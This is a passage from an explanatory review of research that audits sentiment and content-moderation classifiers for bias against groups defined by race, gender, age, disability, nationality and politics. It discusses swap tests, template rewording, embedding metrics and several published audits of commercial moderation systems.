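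Comparing groups on identical templates changed the result for one model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Overall, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives for this group were sentences in which Black speakers used a reclaimed slur. Flagging those sentences is still a problem for the people who write them, but swapping one group's name for another didn't cause it.

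By contrast, some differences in false negatives remained on identical templates. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. Wang and Song compared the model's stated reasons. Its output described "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. They found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where the model missed the insult to women.

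This comparison comes closer to detecting a value judgement than a difference in error rates does, because the model's explanations contain different standards for the same insult. But the explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict. The model could also have learned the distinction from people who often describe hostility to women as a personal matter. The comparison is therefore evidence of a double standard in the model's answers, but it doesn't show where that standard came from or whether it amounts to an attitude.

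### When equal scores would be wrong

Swap tests usually assume that a fair classifier would give both sentences the same score, but Garg and colleagues point out that some pairs should get different scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not, so a good toxicity classifier should score the first one higher. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Another example is "black power" and "white power", where replacing one word turns a slogan of a civil rights movement into one used by white supremacists.

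Forcing the scores to match can therefore hurt the group the test is meant to protect. Garg and colleagues trained a classifier with a penalty for giving different scores to swapped sentences. It missed 83 toxic comments containing identity terms that the ordinary classifier caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. It also correctly classified 20 comments that the ordinary one got wrong, none of them asymmetric.

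One proposal is to concentrate on harmless comments, where swapping one group term for another is less likely to change the right answer. This helps with "Some people are gay" but not with "black power". The person designing the test must still make a value judgement about which pairs deserve equal scores. If the two comments in a pair deserve different scores, unequal scores may only show that the classifier detects an insult, so they are not evidence of an attitude.

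### Changing the wording

Template results can also depend on details that nobody meant to test. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded established templates while keeping their meaning. For example, they changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They then repeated a standard test of whether a sentiment classifier scored sentences about men and women differently.

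Of the 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different conclusion. Nine no longer showed a significant bias in favour of men, one showed a bias in favour of women, and three showed a bias in favour of men where the original had shown none. In the toxicity results, rewording reduced the false positive equality difference from 7.69 to 5.78 but raised the false negative equality difference from 1.22 to 2.77.

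*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends testing statistically whether swapping one group for another has a larger effect than harmless changes to the text. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) makes a similar comparison using placebo swaps. The researchers replaced terms for Muslims and LGBTQ people with "Christian" or "straight" and, as a placebo, replaced "Christian" with "Protestant". If the placebo moves the scores just as much, the classifier may simply be sensitive to any change of word.

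Varying the wording also helps test whether a classifier has an attitude, because an attitude should be stable. A bias that disappears when "makes" becomes "is feeling" is not stable enough to count as one. But a bias that survives many rewordings may still be only a strong association with a single word that appears in all of them.

### From embeddings to decisions

Another approach is to measure bias in the word embeddings instead of the classifier's decisions. The usual method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues adapted from the Implicit Association Test. It is quick and doesn't require labelled comments. Many researchers assumed that a lower WEAT score would mean less bias in any program built on the embeddings.

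Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested that assumption with hundreds of models. They made embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the text used to compute them or by adjusting the finished embeddings. For each version they calculated the WEAT score, trained a program on the embeddings, and measured how much better it worked for one group than for another. The programs either detected hate speech in English or Spanish or worked out whom a pronoun refers to.

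No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. For English hate speech, WEAT scores had no overall relationship with the difference in how well the detector caught hate against men and women. The correlation was moderately positive when finished embeddings were adjusted and moderately negative when the training text was changed. The clearest positive results came from the pronoun task, and only with one of the two types of embedding.

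One possible explanation is that the researchers measured slightly different biases in the embeddings and the programs. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with matching word lists. The correlation became moderate to high for the pronoun task, but there was still little or none for hate speech. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports a similar gap between associations and decisions in language models.

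In Speer's experiment, biased embeddings led directly to biased scores, but that classifier only averaged the scores of individual words, so nothing could counteract a bad association. A hate speech detector also learns from labelled comments how to use the embeddings, and may learn to ignore some associations or acquire new ones.

WEAT is designed to measure association. A WEAT score alone can't establish whether an association affects a classifier's decisions, so it can't settle whether the association passes Nosek and Hansen's test. A developer could therefore lower the score without making the classifier fairer.

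### Counting what a classifier flags

Researchers and platforms often use classifiers to compare groups, for example by counting how many comments about each group are toxic. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) shows how the rule for turning scores into labels can distort these comparisons. Its classifier detects appeals to values such as security and achievement in news articles and party manifestos, but the same arithmetic applies to toxicity.

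Suppose 14% of comments about one group are toxic and 6% of comments about another, a difference of 8 percentage points. A classifier catches half of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, whichever group they mention:

- First group: 14% × 0.5 + 86% × 0.05 = 11.3% flagged
- Second group: 6% × 0.5 + 94% × 0.05 = 7.7% flagged
- Difference: 3.6 percentage points

The classifier has the same error rates for both groups, so it has no bias by Dixon's measure. But the difference between the groups' shares of flagged comments is only 0.45 times the real difference between their shares of toxic comments. When error rates are equal, this factor is the share of toxic comments the classifier catches minus the share of harmless comments it flags.

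If the error rates differ, the count can exaggerate the difference instead. In Yeste and Rosso's expert labels, appeals to novelty and excitement were 4.8 percentage points more common in manifestos than in news. In the classifier's output, the difference was 8.5 points when the threshold was chosen to get the best score on a standard benchmark. At that threshold, the classifier found 28% too many mentions of values overall, while at the default threshold of 0.5 it found 39% too few.

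They recommend checking group comparisons against labelled texts from each group. In their tests, about 20 labelled documents per group were enough to improve on simple counts for the clearest differences. Without such a check, if a classifier flags comments about gay people more often, it could be because people attack them more often, because the classifier makes more mistakes about them, or both, so the count alone can't establish that the classifier is biased, let alone that it has an attitude.

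## What have audits of sentiment tools found?

Counterfactual swaps avoid the problem with simple counts because they change only the group mentioned in a sentence, which normally leaves the events and the writer's opinions the same. Researchers have used them to test sentiment tools for bias linked to race, gender, age, disability and nationality. Most of these audits date from 2018 to 2024, so they are outdated as a guide to particular products, although some of the tools are still in use.

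### Race and gender in 219 systems

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition. Each system took a tweet and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how angry, afraid, sad or joyful its writer was, or how positive the writer felt overall. The organisers also gave the teams 8,640 test sentences without saying what they were for. These came from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was heartbreaking", which the researchers filled with first names or with pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad".

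For race, they compared the average score for 20 African American names with the average for 20 European American names. The table shows how many systems had a statistically significant difference in each direction.

| What the system scored | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
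| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Positive sentiment | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Of the systems tested, 186 (85%) scored the two sets of names differently, and 151 of those gave African American names the less favourable scores, meaning more anger, fear or sadness, or less joy or positive sentiment.

The differences were small. In the 29 systems that usually gave African American names lower scores for positive sentiment, the average gap was about 0.01 in the sentences where those names scored lower. A gap that size would rarely change the result for a single tweet, but it could matter when comparing averages over thousands of tweets.

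Gender made a significant difference in 167 systems (76%), but the direction of the difference varied. More systems scored sentences about women higher for anger, joy and positive sentiment, while more scored sentences about men higher for fear. The average differences were at most 0.03, but changing a single gendered word moved one score by 0.34.

A system without a significant difference was not necessarily fairer. On the anger task, the 12 systems that passed the gender test had larger differences between paired sentences (about 0.04) than those that failed (about 0.02). They passed because their errors went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of them also did poorly on ordinary tweets.

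Kiritchenko and Mohammad's own baseline system learned only from single words in the competition's labelled tweets. Its racial differences were tiny (under 0.002) and went the opposite way from the bias in other systems, with African American names scoring as more positive. The other systems therefore probably didn't learn their racial bias from the labelled tweets. It more likely came from resources that many teams added, such as word embeddings and sentiment word lists, but the researchers did not test each resource separately.

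### Old and young

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, also from 2018, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a blogging community of older adults. They replaced these words with "young", "younger" or "youngest" and ran both versions through 15 popular sentiment tools. Many of the bloggers were challenging negative views of ageing, so low scores are unlikely to be due to hostile writers.

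The "young" sentences were 66% more likely than the same sentences with "old" to score as positive rather than neutral. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they scored as negative.

The team's statistical model included a separate adjustment for trained tools, so the 66% figure strictly applies only to word lists, and only to those validated on something other than social media. For the corresponding trained tools, the ratio is 1.66 × 0.59, or about 0.98, which is practically no difference. When the researchers analysed the tools one at a time, only four were significantly more likely to rate the "young" sentences as positive, and three of those were word lists.

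Some of the swaps also changed the meaning. The bloggers' sentence "Old age is worth waiting for" makes little sense with "young". Other swaps changed little besides the person's age. "This old guy was 3 or 4 feet from the tide line" scored less positively than the same sentence about a young guy.

Díaz and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias by training their own word-counting classifier on more than a million tweets. When trained on all the tweets, its average confidence that a sentence was positive was 0.067 higher for "young" than for "old". After they removed the 13,781 tweets containing these words from the training data, the gap fell to 0.006.

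They concluded that the bias came from the labels on those tweets. But the labels came automatically from the emoticons people had typed, and no annotator had judged the tweets. A tweet that complained about an old phone and included a sad face would have trained the classifier to associate "old" with negative sentiment. This is good evidence for the association reading, at least for this classifier. It is weaker evidence that the repair works, because a word-counting classifier can't score a word as negative if it never saw that word in training.

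### Disability, one word at a time

In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, Venkit and Wilson (2021) tested two tools based on word lists (VADER and TextBlob) and two trained ones (Google's service and DistilBERT, a small language model). They filled ten templates with clinical terms such as "hearing loss" and "depression", everyday terms such as "deaf" and "autistic", or ordinary adjectives such as "tall". The table shows average scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, for two neutral templates, one about the parents of a child and the other about a neighbour with a butterfly garden.

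| Tool and sentence | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER, parents | −0.31 | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| VADER, garden | −0.31 | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| TextBlob, parents | 0.00 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| TextBlob, garden | 0.00 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Google, parents | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Google, garden | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT, parents | −0.92 | −0.94 | 0.98 |
| DistilBERT, garden | −0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

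VADER and TextBlob gave the same scores whether the sentence was about parents or a garden, presumably because neither setting contained a word they score. The trained tools' scores changed with the setting. The everyday terms barely lowered DistilBERT's score in the butterfly garden sentence, but in the sentence about parents they lowered it far more than they lowered the score of either word-list tool. DistilBERT rarely gives scores near zero, which exaggerates the drop. When Venkit and Wilson put the same terms into 141 real tweets about disability, DistilBERT's average score was about −0.63 with disability terms and −0.47 with ordinary adjectives.

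The word lists' scores for disability terms are not consistent with a settled view of disabled people. TextBlob gave negative scores to "autistic" but not to "autism", and to "mentally handicapped" but not to "physically handicapped". VADER penalised the clinical terms more heavily than the everyday ones, while TextBlob did not penalise them at all.

Some of these scores may also reflect the condition rather than the people who have it. Depression is bad to experience, so people who rate the word as negative for a word list aren't necessarily judging anyone who is depressed. That explanation is less convincing for the −0.50 that TextBlob gives "My neighbour is a blind person", since the sentence doesn't describe anything bad happening to the neighbour.

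Venkit and Wilson also ran the tweets through two toxicity classifiers. One gave an average toxicity score of 0.30 with everyday disability terms and 0.09 with ordinary adjectives. The other, from a competition about reducing unintended bias, did little better, with 0.25 and 0.06. Both gave clinical terms much lower scores than everyday ones. "Autistic" and "mentally handicapped" scored especially high, perhaps because people also use such words as insults.

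### Names from other countries

In their name-swapping audit, Barriere and Cifuentes used about 15,000 names from 194 countries. They tested a multilingual sentiment classifier that was being downloaded more than a million times a month and a classifier that estimates whether a writer supports or opposes something.

With English texts, British men's names reduced the number of "in favour" verdicts by 3% compared with the original names, while Italian and Turkish men's names reduced it by 12%. But "against" verdicts rose by 13% with British men's names and by only 5% with Turkish ones, so the results don't point to a simple preference for English-speaking countries.

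Across languages, the sentiment classifier tended to favour names from the language of the text. Barriere and Cifuentes call this "AI Xenophobia", but the favoured group changes with the language, so the result doesn't fit a fixed dislike of any one nationality. The classifier may be responding to how well a name matches the text around it.

A second paper by Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, reported changes of up to 23% in hate speech detection and up to 60% in predictions of negative emotions such as anger. They also compared the scores with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The results suggested that pretraining data mattered more for names from English-speaking countries.

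### Language models and neutral sentences

Many of the sentences that first drew attention to this bias, such as "I'm gay", are neutral. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were bad at recognising neutral text in general. The study tested five models on 7,323 tweets that annotators had labelled neutral. GPT-4 Turbo classified 62.5% of them as positive or negative, and Gemma 2, the smallest model, misclassified 90.2%. A smaller model trained to classify tweets misclassified only 27.3%, but its error rate rose to 57.2% on Reddit comments.

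Chen and colleagues give the example "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow," which ChatGPT labelled negative, with the explanation that the speaker was not looking forward to the new week. They call this polarity association bias, meaning that a word or situation is associated with an emotion even when the writer expresses none. The errors were more common in texts with more words from certain categories, including work, religion, family and death.

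A model that assigns emotion to neutral sentences could easily do so based on the name of a group. However, the researchers did not swap identity terms, so their results don't show that any group gets worse scores. They also say that the correlations don't establish a cause. The models were already old when the study appeared in December 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current ones.

### Stigma in polite language

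A sentiment tool can also miss hostility. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 470 news and Reddit texts that mentioned one of six conditions, such as schizophrenia or alcoholism. Annotators with expertise in stigma decided that 87 of the texts expressed or described it. In one, the writer used no insults but didn't want a woman with a history of alcohol problems anywhere near the family.

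Off-the-shelf classifiers could hardly tell stigmatizing text from non-stigmatizing text. General sentiment, sentiment towards the condition and hate speech labels were not significantly related to stigma. Toxicity scores did only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. The task was unusually hard because the researchers had added borderline cases and texts on which models disagreed. The annotators' initial agreement was only moderate.

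All the texts named a condition, so the study could not test whether the name itself lowered a score. It did show that a low score is poor evidence that the writer stigmatises people with the condition. A frightened account of one's own illness can score low, while a calm refusal to live near someone with schizophrenia may not.

Baes and colleagues also asked four language models directly whether each text contained stigma. With a minimal prompt, the share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled as stigmatising was 31 percentage points higher than the annotators' share for schizophrenia and 10 points higher for ADHD. One model wrongly labelled a question about whether cannabis can lead to schizophrenia as stigma. Adding definitions, examples and the annotators' decision rules to the prompt brought Claude's rate for schizophrenia to within about one point of theirs. There were only about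 80 texts about each condition, and the researchers warn against treating the differences between conditions as reliable.

### Mistaking the tool's bias for the public's

Social scientists use sentiment tools to study public attitudes because the tools can process far more text than people can read. For *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) assembled 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 that mention groups defined by race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight or skin tone. They scored the posts with VADER, TextBlob and the trained classifier Stanza. The table shows the combined scores for a sample of 60,551 posts, in standardised units where zero is roughly average.

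| Groups compared | Posts about the marginalised group | Posts about the dominant group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| Disabled and non-disabled | −0.14 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Fat and thin | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| Gay and straight | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| Old and young | 0.09 | 0.03 | +0.06 |
| Dark-skinned and light-skinned | 0.07 | −0.06 | +0.13 |

The tone was more negative for the marginalised group in four of the six comparisons. Hemmatian and colleagues had planned these comparisons to check that their scores were valid, because they expected people to write more negatively about marginalised groups. They say they can't yet explain the two reversals.

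A biased tool would pass this check. Hemmatian and colleagues warn that if a tool's training data links a group with hostile language, the tool can produce a difference between groups that isn't in what people wrote. In this sample, Stanza classified 64% of the posts as negative, VADER 35% and TextBlob 20%. Averaging the three tools' results helps when their errors differ, but it can't remove a bias they share.

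The disability result is particularly doubtful because VADER and TextBlob are the two word-list tools that Venkit and Wilson found to penalise disability terms in neutral sentences. Some of the 0.15 gap could exist even if Reddit users wrote about disabled and non-disabled people in the same way. The result for age is harder to dismiss. The word lists that Díaz and colleagues tested tended to favour "young", yet posts about old people scored higher in ISAAC. If ISAAC's tools share that tendency, the real difference is larger than the table shows.

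Events and writers also affect these scores. Posts about race more than tripled in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. A post condemning the murder would be negative in tone without being hostile to Black people. Other posts are openly hostile, and the search terms used to build the corpus included slurs. The average score combines these influences with any effect of the group's name.

An invented example shows why more data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people write about two groups in the same tone, and an accurate tool would give both an average of 0.10. A biased tool subtracts 0.15 whenever a post names the second group:

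- First group: 0.10
- Second group: 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05
- Apparent difference in public attitudes: 0.15

A researcher might dismiss the 0.15 difference as chance in a sample of 100 posts. Increasing the sample to 100 million almost eliminates the margin of error but not the difference, so the researcher becomes more confident in a false conclusion.

The tool's bias may come from public opinion, but often not that of the people being studied. Díaz and colleagues advise researchers to treat a trained tool's score as an approximation of the opinions of the people represented in its training data. If those people were mostly young Twitter users, a study of older bloggers would partly measure what young people had tweeted years earlier. Someone using the Polish emotion model to compare news coverage of politicians could mistake the lower scores it gives the ruling coalition for evidence of hostile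 reporting.

Changes over time are somewhat safer to study, because a fixed bias affects every year equally. In ISAAC, the yearly tone of posts about sexuality correlated at 0.71 with American support for same-sex marriage in Gallup polls. But both rose over the period, and their year-to-year changes were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). A fixed tool can also create a false trend if people's vocabulary changes, for instance from "homosexual" to "gay".

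A researcher can estimate how much of a score gap comes from the tool by swapping the group terms in the posts and scoring them again. If replacing "disabled" with "non-disabled" raises the average score by 0.10 in posts where both words make sense, the tool probably accounts for about 0.10 of a 0.15 gap. People can also label the writer's stance in a sample of posts about each group, which would help distinguish hostile posts from posts that report bad news. ISAAC includes the posts and the separate scores from all three tools, so other researchers could run both checks on it.

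## What have audits of toxicity and moderation tools found?

Audits have found that moderation tools flag harmless text that mentions certain groups, and that they rate the same insult differently depending on its target. People often confuse these two findings. When a moderation tool gives a group's name a bad score, someone's post may be removed, whereas the same error in a sentiment tool usually produces a misleading average.

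These findings can look like opposite biases. Flagging "I am a gay man" seems hostile to gay people, but flagging an insult to gay people while allowing the same insult to straight people seems to protect gay people.

### Flagging harmless text

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five systems: Perspective, the moderation services of Google Cloud and OpenAI, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They used 543,859 short texts, such as comments and tweets, and 23,722 longer ones, mostly film plots and summaries of television episodes. For the films and episodes, they took age ratings as the standard, reasoning that a tool had no good reason to flag the plot summary of a film suitable for 13-year-olds.

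The team tagged the texts for nine identities, including majority groups such as men and white people, and calculated a ratio they call speech suppression:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

Claude, for example, wrongly flagged about 8% of the longer texts overall and 24.7% of those about men, a ratio of about 3. For tools that return scores instead of verdicts, the researchers compared median scores.

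Every system had a ratio above 1 for at least one group. Perspective was among the most even, which Proebsting and colleagues credit to Jigsaw's long work on the problem. Its worst ratio was 1.58, for short texts about LGBT people. The affected groups included some that are not marginalised. OpenAI's highest ratio was 5.05, for longer texts about men, and Llama Guard's highest ratio for short texts was 2.33, for those about white people.

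Films about men may contain more shootings, which could explain why OpenAI's system flags them without the word "men" itself having any effect. Of the 50 wrongly flagged longer texts that Proebsting and colleagues read for OpenAI, 29 featured violence. The team accepts that it can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of the plots associated with it. Google's service also scores texts for topics such as health and religion, and the team used each text's highest score in any category. A story about a disabled person could therefore count as suppressed because the service had correctly recognised that it was about health.

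Template sentences avoid both the shootings and most of the other differences in content. The team ran the templates that Dixon and colleagues had built at Jigsaw, with these results for harmless sentences:

| Group named | Perspective (scores) | OpenAI (verdicts) | Llama Guard (verdicts) | Claude (verdicts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT | 3.60 | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Straight | 2.28 | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
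| White | 1.29 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 5.15 |
| Non-white | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Non-Christian | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

OpenAI had trained its system on similar templates, which seems to have worked for race and religion but not for sexual orientation. The ratio was high for "straight" as well as for LGBT terms. A link between any mention of sexual orientation and sexual content would explain that, while a dislike of gay people would not. In the larger collection, the tools did tend to flag texts about both groups as sexual.

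Non-Christian religions show the opposite pattern. In the full collection, all five systems were more likely to flag or give high scores to harmless texts about them, but in the templates the ratio is below 1 for all four tools in the table. The name of a religion alone was probably not the trigger. Many of the wrongly flagged comments were arguments about politics or religion, and the tools may have been reacting to the arguing.

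### Too strict and too lenient at once

Proebsting and colleagues deliberately ignored hateful text that the tools missed. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, counted both missed hate and harmless text wrongly flagged. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to five commercial services. The table gives the services' error rates on two datasets, Civil Comments and SBIC, each half hateful and half harmless. The hate in Civil Comments is mostly explicit, while SBIC focuses on stereotypes and hints.

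| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service flagged at least half of the harmless text in both datasets. On a third dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jews. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged sentences were false positives. Google may have chosen to flag too much rather than too little, expecting a human moderator to check the results. Perspective's low rate of false positives on Civil Comments is less impressive than it looks, because Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, also published that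 dataset.

The researchers then swapped 34 pairs of identity terms. Terms for LGBT people raised the scores on every service, and "gay" had the strongest effect, raising them by 0.24 on average. Terms for Latino people mostly got slightly lower scores than "white" did. Scores from OpenAI's service changed the least.

To understand individual mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a score, and two of them read about 2,000 of the mistakes. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the hateful texts that the services missed expressed hatred indirectly. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" had often lowered the score. Amazon's service also missed attacks that used an unfamiliar or misspelled word for the target.

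Hostility toward gay people doesn't easily explain why a classifier would flag harmless sentences that name them and miss attacks that don't. Someone who disliked gay people would have no reason to be stricter about an attack that names them than about one that only hints at them. A classifier that treats the group's name as evidence of hate would make both errors.

The data could easily teach a classifier to treat a group's name as a sign of hate speech. In one of the datasets, annotators had labelled as hate speech 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral name for a marginalised group. By contrast, Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the companies' training data contained too few attacks on Latino and Asian people for a classifier to learn that association. They could only infer this from the outputs, because they had no access to the training data.

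A tool can also penalise writers who mention no group. Hartmann and colleagues summarise earlier work by Maarten Sap and others, including *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), as finding that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of white-aligned English. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites a recent audit in which several language models rated the same sentences as more toxic in African American English than in standard American English. Swapping the names of groups won't detect this bias, because it depends on how someone writes.

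### Insults to women and insults to men

The best-known evidence that moderation tools classify the same insult differently depending on the group it targets comes from *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. David Rozado put 356 negative adjectives into 19 sentence templates, changing only the group named. If he used every adjective in every template, he had 6,764 sentences per group. He ran them through OpenAI's moderation system as it was in January 2023 and counted how many it labelled hateful.

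The system was much more likely to flag a negative comment about women than the same comment about men. It also flagged comments about liberals more often than those about conservatives, and comments about Democrats more often than those about Republicans. Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives, so the pattern did not depend on a few odd words.

Rozado interprets the results politically, arguing that the system mostly protected the groups that rank as disadvantaged in "left-leaning hierarchies of perceived vulnerability". If he is right, the scores contain a value judgement about whose injuries matter more, made by the people who built the system or supplied its data.

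He also reports results that don't fit. Liberals and Democrats are not generally seen as disadvantaged, yet the system protected them more than it protected their opponents. It also gave no special protection to old people, poor people or people with little education, all of whom the left usually regards as vulnerable.

OpenAI's written policy explains part of this better than a hierarchy does. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, quote the company's definition of hate, which lists race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste, but not age, income or education. If the list was much the same in 2023, a system that followed it would have been less likely to flag insults to the old or the poor, though leaving those categories out is itself a value judgement.

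The policy can't explain the rest. It names gender without specifying which one, so it should protect men and women equally. It doesn't mention politics, so it gives no reason to treat Democrats and Republicans differently. The gap between the parties best supports Rozado's suspicion of a political bias, although he couldn't trace its source. His list of possible sources of political bias in ChatGPT includes the training text, the people who rated its answers, the instructions they received and the designers' decisions.

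### How one link can produce both findings

The gap between women and men has a duller possible explanation. If online abuse targets women more often than men, a classifier can learn that "women" is weak evidence of hate. An invented example shows how this would affect insults and harmless sentences. Suppose the word "women" adds 1.0 to a sentence's log-odds of being hateful, "men" adds nothing, and the threshold is 0.5:

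| Sentence | Score with "men" | Score with "women" |
|---|---|---|
| A mild insult (log-odds −0.4 without the group) | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| A harmless remark (log-odds −3.0 without the group) | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The classifier gives higher hate scores to remarks about women, so it flags the insult only when it targets women. Someone who tests it with insults, as Rozado did, will conclude that it favours women, while someone who tests it with harmless remarks will find the same higher scores and conclude that it is biased against them.

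Rozado tested only negative sentences, so his results can't show whether the names had the same effect on harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues tested harmless sentences on OpenAI's service a year later and found that terms for women raised hate scores slightly, but OpenAI may have changed the system in between. Statistical associations could therefore still explain the gap between women and men. They explain the gap between political parties less well, unless the training data contained more abuse of Democrats than of Republicans or annotators judged abuse of Democrats more severely. In the second case, the association would reflect the annotators' politics.

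### Seven systems and 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran a much larger version of the test. They built sentences from four parts: "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society", and sometimes a call to action. This gave 7,668 hostile sentences per group. Positive and neutral sentences brought the total to more than 1.3 million.

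They scored these with seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. These are the average scores for hostile sentences across all seven, from 0 to 1:

| Category of target | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 |
| Race | 0.786 |
| Gender | 0.769 |
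| Religion | 0.737 |
| Disability | 0.719 |
| Occupation | 0.696 |
| Migration | 0.686 |
| Age | 0.599 |
| Class | 0.576 |
| Education | 0.557 |
| Ideology | 0.557 |
| Special interests, such as animal rights | 0.500 |

The categories in OpenAI's definition of hate are near the top of the table, and age, class and education are near the bottom, much as in Rozado's results. But the 125 "groups" include slurs as well as neutral names. Going by the published list, five of the eight terms for sexual orientation are slurs, while the terms for education are mostly phrases like "graduate students". A sentence that combines a slur with a hostile phrase contains two insults, so it ought to score higher. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the gap between sexual orientation and education is due to the group rather than the slurs.

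Fasching and Lelkes emphasise how much the systems' scores differ for identical sentences. Average scores for hostile sentences about Christians ranged from 0.588 to 0.970. Most of that range reflects how the systems score hostile sentences in general, whichever group they target. Mistral's moderation service, which gives high scores to nearly every hostile sentence, averaged 0.943 across all groups, while Perspective averaged 0.514, an even wider gap.

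To find out whether a system treats one group differently from another, it is better to compare the two groups within that system. Fasching and Lelkes also report scores for "woke people", which allows this comparison for six of the seven:

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
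| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

All six gave hostile sentences about Christians higher scores, and the difference was by far the largest for OpenAI's moderation service. This is hard to reconcile with a simple left-wing hierarchy, but it fits OpenAI's policy, which covers religion but not politics. Rozado tested a different model, so this result doesn't refute his, but it weakens the case for applying his to moderation tools in general.

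Even these differences need to be interpreted carefully, because the seven systems don't use a common scale. GPT-4o and Claude were asked to rate each sentence from 1 to 10, Perspective returns a toxicity score, and the moderation services return something like a confidence score. GPT-4o and Perspective both averaged 0.588 for Christians, but that doesn't mean they agreed. The thresholds differ too. Judging by their verdicts, OpenAI's service flagged text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flagged text above about 0.63, so a sentence that scored 0.5 on both would be flagged as hateful only by OpenAI's.

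For the language models, the score at which a sentence was flagged also depended on the group. Mistral Large started to flag sentences about Christians at a score of around 0.4 and sentences about Asian people at around 0.5, so two sentences with the same hatefulness score could get different verdicts. This is closer to a double standard than a difference in scores is, though it could still come from patterns in the training data.

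Some of the differences in how the tools treat groups may be correct, because the same wording isn't equally insulting to every group. The phrase "need to go back to where they came from" is a familiar attack on immigrants but puzzling when aimed at Lutherans, and nobody writes "Some graduate students are diluting our heritage". "All Nazis are evil" is also hostile, but few moderators would want to remove it.

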